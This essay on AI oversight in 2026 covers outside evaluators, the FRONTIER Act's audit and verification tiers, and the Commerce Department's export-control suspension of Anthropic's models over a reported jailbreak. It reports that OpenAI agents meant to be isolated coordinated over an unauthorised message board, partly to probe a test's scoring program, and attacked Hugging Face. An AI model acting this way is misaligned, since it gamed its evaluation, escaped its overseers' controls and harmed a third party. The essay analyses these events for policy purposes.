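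These methods could make an international agreement easier to accept. Two rival governments might agree to limit training but refuse to show each other their most advanced models. Each could prove that it had kept to the limit without revealing the models. A hostile state with its own laboratories could probably defeat the protection on some chips, so Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering rather than ones that nobody can break into. He compares this to nuclear inspections, which are meant to detect cheating in time to respond.

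The methods that an agreement would need most are among the least developed. Until they work on whole data centres, governments would have to rely mainly on inspectors, electricity records and information about chip sales. Inspectors cannot watch every site all the time, and governments cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone.

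## Do outside evaluators answer to the public or to the companies?

Chip records can show how much computation a company used, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous or its safeguards work. To find that out, someone has to examine the model and question the people who built it. In 2026, companies and legislators proposed several ways for outsiders to do this. Some would work inside an AI company at its invitation. Others would be auditors the company was legally required to hire, or private firms with a federal licence. The company they examined would not employ them, but it might still choose them, pay them and decide what they saw.

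### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside organisations examine internal records related to the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety.

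In a report published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could investigate what had happened on its own servers, but it would have struggled to produce this account without OpenAI's help.

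That help was voluntary, since no law entitled METR or Redwood to see a document or interview an employee. If they thought a record was missing, they could ask for it, and tell the public if OpenAI refused. They could not order the company to repair its network, stop running the agents or compensate anyone. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI supplied information and faced questions, but its investigators could at most damage its reputation. A company that expected a very embarrassing report could avoid that damage by not inviting investigators.

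### Evaluators by invitation

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, in an essay that also called on the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

Embedded evaluators could learn more than the July investigators did, because they would be there before anything went wrong. They might, for example, see managers dismiss a failed safety test to meet a release date. But evaluators who stay long may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day, and they could lose their place over a harsh report.

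Whether outside evaluators answer to the public or to the companies depends largely on their contracts. In early October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The most important terms are whether evaluators can publish without the company's approval and whether they can take concerns to a regulator. A good contract would allow both and make it hard for the company to end it early. It would still be a private agreement that the two sides could change without a vote and that the public could not enforce.

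The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Congress did not vote on it. A company that broke its promises would risk the president's disapproval rather than a penalty fixed by law, and a president may be more lenient with friendly companies.

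### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the records and point out what is missing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how safe it is for employees to do this. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at least two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

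Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. All three researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage other employees from speaking, and Balesni and Korbak thought OpenAI might use them as an excuse to pull back from METR.

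OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also did not say whether it had told the three about the additional breach. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dispute believed the researchers, but leaves open whether the company was justified.

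Whoever is right, an employee who now gets a call from an evaluator has reason to hesitate. A company does need to protect its secrets, including from evaluators who work with its competitors. A statute could address both problems by specifying what employees may tell an approved evaluator and forbidding retaliation against those who follow the rules. Without a statute, the company both writes the rules and decides whether someone has broken them.

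### Audits under state law

With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards for frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that become a national standard before Congress acts. Companies have useful knowledge about which audits are practical, and elected legislators made the final decision. But a company that helps write the standard can steer it towards what it already does. If it does, the public learns little from an audit that finds full compliance.

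California legislators have considered two other approaches. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which would have given them a strong reason to seek certification. But a carelessly issued certificate could have left an injured person with no one to sue. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

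### Three sizes of developer

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Erin Houchin, describing a breakout that week from a developer's testing environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

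The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, and sort developers into three tiers. Each tier would have its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours.
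- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the government to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate.

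The heavier duties would apply only to developers that meet both financial tests, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would escape them, as it would in California and New York. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, so only Congress could extend the rules to efficient models below 10^26 operations.

Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, since losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even during internal use. But the 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant, so the company might not have had to report the attack much before July.

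### The difference between an audit and an assessment

The annual audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two senior managers will approve every release. The auditor looks for the two approvals, and if they are there, the developer has complied, even if the model is dangerous. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but each developer would still choose many of its own tests and limits.

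A verification organisation would judge whether the safety measures are good enough. The legal standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an average of 10 deaths a year. If the model also helps doctors save 200 lives a year, one verifier could reasonably approve it, while another could reasonably refuse because it gave more weight to the possibility of 10,000 people dying at once. Dahl argued that this kind of question has no expert answer. Under the bill, Congress would set the standard, but a private organisation would give the first answer.

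A very large developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and personnel, and could impose only narrow security rules to protect secrets. The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government sees the report. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether it considers the response adequate.

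However, the recommendations are not binding. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not filing the required reports, but none for leaving out a recommended safeguard. The Under Secretary could ask for another assessment, and the public could read about the disagreement. But unless the developer had violated its own framework or another rule, the government could force a change only by treating the danger as an emergency.

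| | Investigation of the July attack | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | OpenAI agreed to admit METR and Redwood | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who can remove it? | OpenAI could end its access | The developer | The developer, or the Under Secretary by revoking its licence |
| What can it see? | Internal records that OpenAI agreed to share | Whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance | Whatever it reasonably needs to judge safety |
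| Who gets the findings? | The public, through published reports | The developer first, then officials and the public | The Under Secretary and the developer together, then the public |
| Can it order a stop? | No | No | No, but it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary |

The public would receive redacted versions of both kinds of report. Developers could remove trade secrets and details that might help an attacker, but would have to say what kind of material they removed and why. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions in a verifier's report. The bill gives journalists no such right, and exempts the verification reports held by the department from the Freedom of Information Act. If the Under Secretary wanted to avoid embarrassing a company or the administration, the public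 would have to rely on another official to object.

### Do competing verifiers adapt faster than an agency?

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write a perfect set of tests into law. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman wants a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Under the bill, each licence applicant would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. If one organisation found a better way to detect hidden abilities in a model, it could use the method at once and others could then copy it, whereas an agency might need a year or more to change its rules.

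This is a good argument against writing one test into a statute. It is less convincing against an agency that can choose its own tests, since such an agency could also adopt a new one quickly. Competition might still help if several organisations tried different methods and the government could compare their results. But the verifiers would be competing for the developers' business. A developer wants an approval that satisfies regulators at little cost and without delaying its release, so the most demanding verifier may have trouble finding clients.

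The market would also be small. If five companies were in the top tier and one verifier worked for two of them, losing one client could cost it half its verification income. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, although the Under Secretary's rules might restrict this.

The bill tries to counter this pressure through licensing. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. If models that a verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could obscure the serious ones.

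Victims of a failure would have little power over the verifiers. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A hospital that lost its computer systems in an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue the verifier for the cost, however careless the assessment had been. Without some protection, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers, and few verifiers would enter the market. But with this much immunity, the accountability for outcomes that Freedman describes would depend almost entirely on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke licences.

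The government could remove much of the conflict by choosing the verifiers itself. The bill already lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees to fund a public register. Congress could fund verification the same way and have the Under Secretary assign a verifier to each company for a fixed term. This would give verifiers less reason to please the companies but more reason to please the Under Secretary, and they could still use different methods.

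The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report to lawmakers each year on how many verifiers have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and what threatens their independence. This is a useful check because the office does not answer to the Commerce Secretary or depend on developers for money. But the report would cover the market as a whole, so it might not reveal that a particular verifier had missed something.

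### FINRA as a model

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded Standards Body for AI. The American securities industry already has a regulator of roughly this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The firms fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

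A single body of this kind avoids one weakness of competing verifiers. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes its inspector cannot hire another. FINRA can also pay specialists more than most government agencies can. But if a single body became too friendly with its industry, no competitor could expose it.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its own board reported that its examiners, despite several warnings, had missed opportunities to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars. Some staff had doubted that the investments he sold were within FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI standards body could make a similar mistake if its rules covered only released models and the danger came from a model that a company used internally. Public funding does not guarantee competence, since the SEC also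 failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud after repeated warnings.

American courts also limit how much power a private regulator can have. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the final say over whether a company could operate might face the same objection. The FRONTIER Act avoids this objection by leaving orders to the Commerce Secretary. Voters can also tell more easily whom to blame for a bad decision, provided they can find out what the verifier recommended.

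### Who can order a stop?

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need that official's agreement.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March.

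1. The developer must stop when it receives the order. It normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The Secretary has to hand over the evidence and show that it supports the order, but can also choose the official who runs the hearing.
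3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that the risk exists.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding based on the facts at each renewal.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The court would have to move quickly, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Judges could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because they would have weighed the risk differently.

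Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no final order would follow and there would be no ordinary review. The Secretary could not reissue the order on the same facts, which limits the abuse. But 45 days could be long enough to ruin a new model's launch, so a Secretary who wanted to favour one company could do considerable damage to its rival.

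Congress would also receive a copy of each order within three days and a report on the use of these powers every six months. It could cancel an order only by passing a law, but its committees could question the Secretary while the order was in force. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the White House could not avoid the hearings and deadlines by using another power for the same purpose.

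The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It apparently would not cover someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model and was running it independently.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security stop a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that covered companies would have to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which partly prompted it, because that attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would cover such an attack because its emergency powers extend to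 development and internal use.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed using government inspectors instead of hired evaluators. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every 10 years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in its own isolated facilities, and its inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The largest developers would then have to answer directly to elected representatives. But they would also have a strong incentive to lobby those representatives before a renewal, and Congress might find it hard to refuse a company that much of the economy depended on.

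### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was not law at the start of December. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By then its sponsors were revising it. The original version would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place. Developers would still face federal audits, but the Illinois legislature could no longer strengthen the rules if those audits proved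 too weak. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also extend independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The power to order corrections would fix the bill's most obvious weakness by letting the government act on a verifier's findings before the danger became an emergency. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear which officials would have this power or how a developer could appeal.

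Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Some Democrats may prefer to write a stronger bill in the new Congress than to accept a compromise in this one. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

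## What happens when a government restricts a model without a specific law?

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Secretary led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. The letter relied on export law, which mainly governs goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a new model because officials had asked it to. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced a month after the letter, would let the Secretary order a company to stop using a dangerous model, but only with set deadlines, a right to a hearing and reports to Congress.

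### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials would also design a voluntary review, in which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that, after lobbying, the review period had reportedly shrunk from 90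 days.

The order says its section on the review does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new AI models. But that disclaimer covers only that section, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using powers it already had under other laws.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while officials were still designing the review. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

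On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

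Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June in a second letter, which the political scientist Andrew Reddie quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The letter allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. Fable stayed under control until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the first letter.

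According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. These duties might be sensible, but they came out of a private negotiation, no legislature had debated them, and they did not apply to Anthropic's competitors.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

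The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted had demonstrated the flaw. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused. In his view, the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and export controls were a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

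Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the letter gave no details of the danger and officials had provided only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one, because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards perfect.

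After two weeks of further investigation, Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including some of its own older and weaker ones. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back. Amazon, the reported source of the warning, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

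The two sides also seem to have measured the danger differently. Anthropic compared the jailbroken model with what attackers could already get elsewhere, while Sacks stressed what the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. The Fable jailbreak would score low for added ability on Anthropic's account, but much higher on Sacks's.

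A common scale would make such disagreements easier to follow. People would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users, which depends on how much risk they are willing to accept. The companies drafting the scale would also be helping to define the danger that could lead a government to restrict their own products.

### What is an "is informed" letter?

An "is informed" letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can send one without inviting public comment, and the letter takes effect immediately. The bureau sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used them against specific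 buyers before publishing a broader rule. The Anthropic letter covered foreigners everywhere, a reach the article calls unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual support to that concern. But the regulation covers only a short list of countries, while the letter also applied to Canadians and Norwegians.

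### Is using a model an export?

The letter is lawful only if export law controls the model and if letting a person use the model counts as exporting it.

Export law controls "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, make or use another controlled item. The department had never before treated a complete AI model as technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, covered only some models' weights. The letter also did not identify which other items Fable and Mythos would help someone make or use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which might have helped Anthropic, since it had released Fable to the public three days earlier.

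Whether access counts as an export depends on who gets access to what. Three invented users show the difference:

- An Indian engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa and can open the file of model weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the weights are controlled technology, the department has a strong case.
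- A French student in Boston types a question into Fable and reads the answer. She never sees the weights or the source code. The department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- A Canadian lawyer in Toronto uses Fable to summarise a contract. The weights stay on a server, and only a question and an answer travel between him and Anthropic. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code.

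The department could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs. That one customer might distil a model is also a weak reason to treat a single contract summary as an export of the whole model.

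Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which particular answers are the controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify, and a foreign user who received them would clearly have received information. This theory fits the danger better, but it would not normally justify blocking the lawyer's contract. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the legal question would depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

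Other laws are no better suited to restricting a model. Presidents can use emergency economic powers to block many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used them to stop some cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and a model's answers might fall within the exemption.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House wrote it with rented chips in mind, but an AI model that runs on a distant server raises the same problem. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. The bill is evidence of that belief but not proof, because a legislature may also pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

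Even if the bill had become law, it might not have supported the whole letter. A court would still have had to decide whether a model is itself a controlled item. The bill also concerns access from abroad, so it might have covered the lawyer in Toronto but not the student in Boston. The department acted without waiting for the bill in June and again in November, when it issued its own rule on foreign chip rentals.

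### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Congress had never given the department this authority and that the model's answers were protected information. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped its case, as Emily Sawicki reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

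No judge therefore decided whether *Legion LegalTech v. United States* was right about the law, and the department can make the same claim about the next model. Short restrictions are hard to test in court because a lawsuit can easily outlast the order it challenges. Losing an important tool for 19 days may still do a company real harm.

### What Congress learned in July

Congress had no part in the decision. Its members got a chance to ask about it in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his budget. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a licence requirement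 without the review that a licence application receives.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. But he also said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

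CAISI's findings could therefore show whether the letter was justified. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Congress would want to know when they reached that view and whether Lutnick had heard it before he signed the letter. The public may never find out, because days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as policy consultant Michelle De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

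Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next company did not volunteer its model for review. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the June order. A company may decline the review, but it risks losing its foreign customers, or all its customers if it cannot tell which ones are foreign. Taking part does not guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions either, since Anthropic had cooperated before it launched Fable. The threat of restrictions makes the review begin to resemble a compulsory licence, which the executive order said it did not authorise.

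Members of both parties were critical. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which gave legislators some leverage. But the controls were no longer in effect by then, and Kessler told them he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

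### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it released the models first to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI said this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

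Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners had access while CAISI tested the models, and that OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman described a cooperative exchange involving the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick. After the administration approved a wide release, OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI described the government's action as a request, which it could in principle have refused. But Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI agreed, so refusing would have been risky. A request is also harder to challenge than an order sent by letter. Legion could ask a judge to cancel such an order, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could only complain about OpenAI's own decision.

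Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government became a shareholder, it could profit from approving OpenAI's models or delaying a competitor's. Without published criteria for approval, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the talks influenced the review.

### Presidential regulation

Presidents of both parties have increasingly regulated parts of the economy directly, without waiting for Congress or the usual agency rulemaking. In *Presidential Regulation*, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) identify three features of this practice. The president relies on constitutional authority or on broad powers granted directly by Congress, courts review the results less strictly than they review agency rules, and the president can skip procedures that slow agencies down, such as consultation between departments.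 Their examples include President Biden's rules for AI developers and the first Trump administration's restrictions on telecommunications equipment.

Meyer and Sitaraman think political deadlock makes this method attractive, since a divided Congress passes few laws. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made ambitious agency rules harder to defend, while courts still defer heavily to presidents on foreign affairs. They argue that restrictions imposed this way are less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

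*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions. The criticism does not fit exactly, because Lutnick acted under a statute and his department's regulations, and Meyer and Sitaraman treat a president's direction of agencies as something different. But the letter had the same weaknesses in practice. The public had no chance to comment, other departments did not formally review it, and the government abandoned it within three weeks. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that such arbitrary and abrupt action undermined the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad.

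Favouritism is another danger. Richard Murphy (2025) warns in *The What, When, How, and Why of Presidential Regulation*, a review of the article, that democracies should be careful about giving anyone the power to choose which domestic groups to favour. There is some reason to suspect favouritism here. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export letter as proof that his department had been right to drop the company. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and they restored Anthropic's models quickly. The evidence is consistent with a grudge, but also with officials improvising in response to a warning they took seriously.

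### The case for acting quickly

Congress can take years to pass a law, and an ordinary agency rule can take months. According to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to its model. If a jailbreak could have turned it into a working weapon, waiting for a public consultation would have been reckless, and explaining the decision in detail might have helped attackers. The government could also lift the suspension later, as it did.

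This is a good case for letting an official suspend a model first and explain the decision later, but not for omitting the explanation once the danger has passed. The danger also wasn't limited to foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The letter singled out foreigners because the department was using export law, and this focus on nationality made the response worse. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

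The need to act quickly was a weaker justification for how officials handled GPT-5.6, because the public did not have the model yet. Officials had time to follow a published procedure, and clear deadlines would have made the delay less of a problem for people who wanted the model for security work.

A statute can also allow urgent action, as the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to go further and create an expert agency for AI, because laws written for other purposes pile up like badly patched software. Creating an agency would take time and bring the problems of delegation that Dahl described. But Congress could first grant an emergency power with an expiry date, then design the agency.

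### The five questions

**Authorisation.** Congress authorised export controls in 2018, but it is doubtful that the law covers this use of them. An elected president created the review by order, without a vote in Congress. The limit on GPT-5.6 had even less formal backing because it was based on a request.

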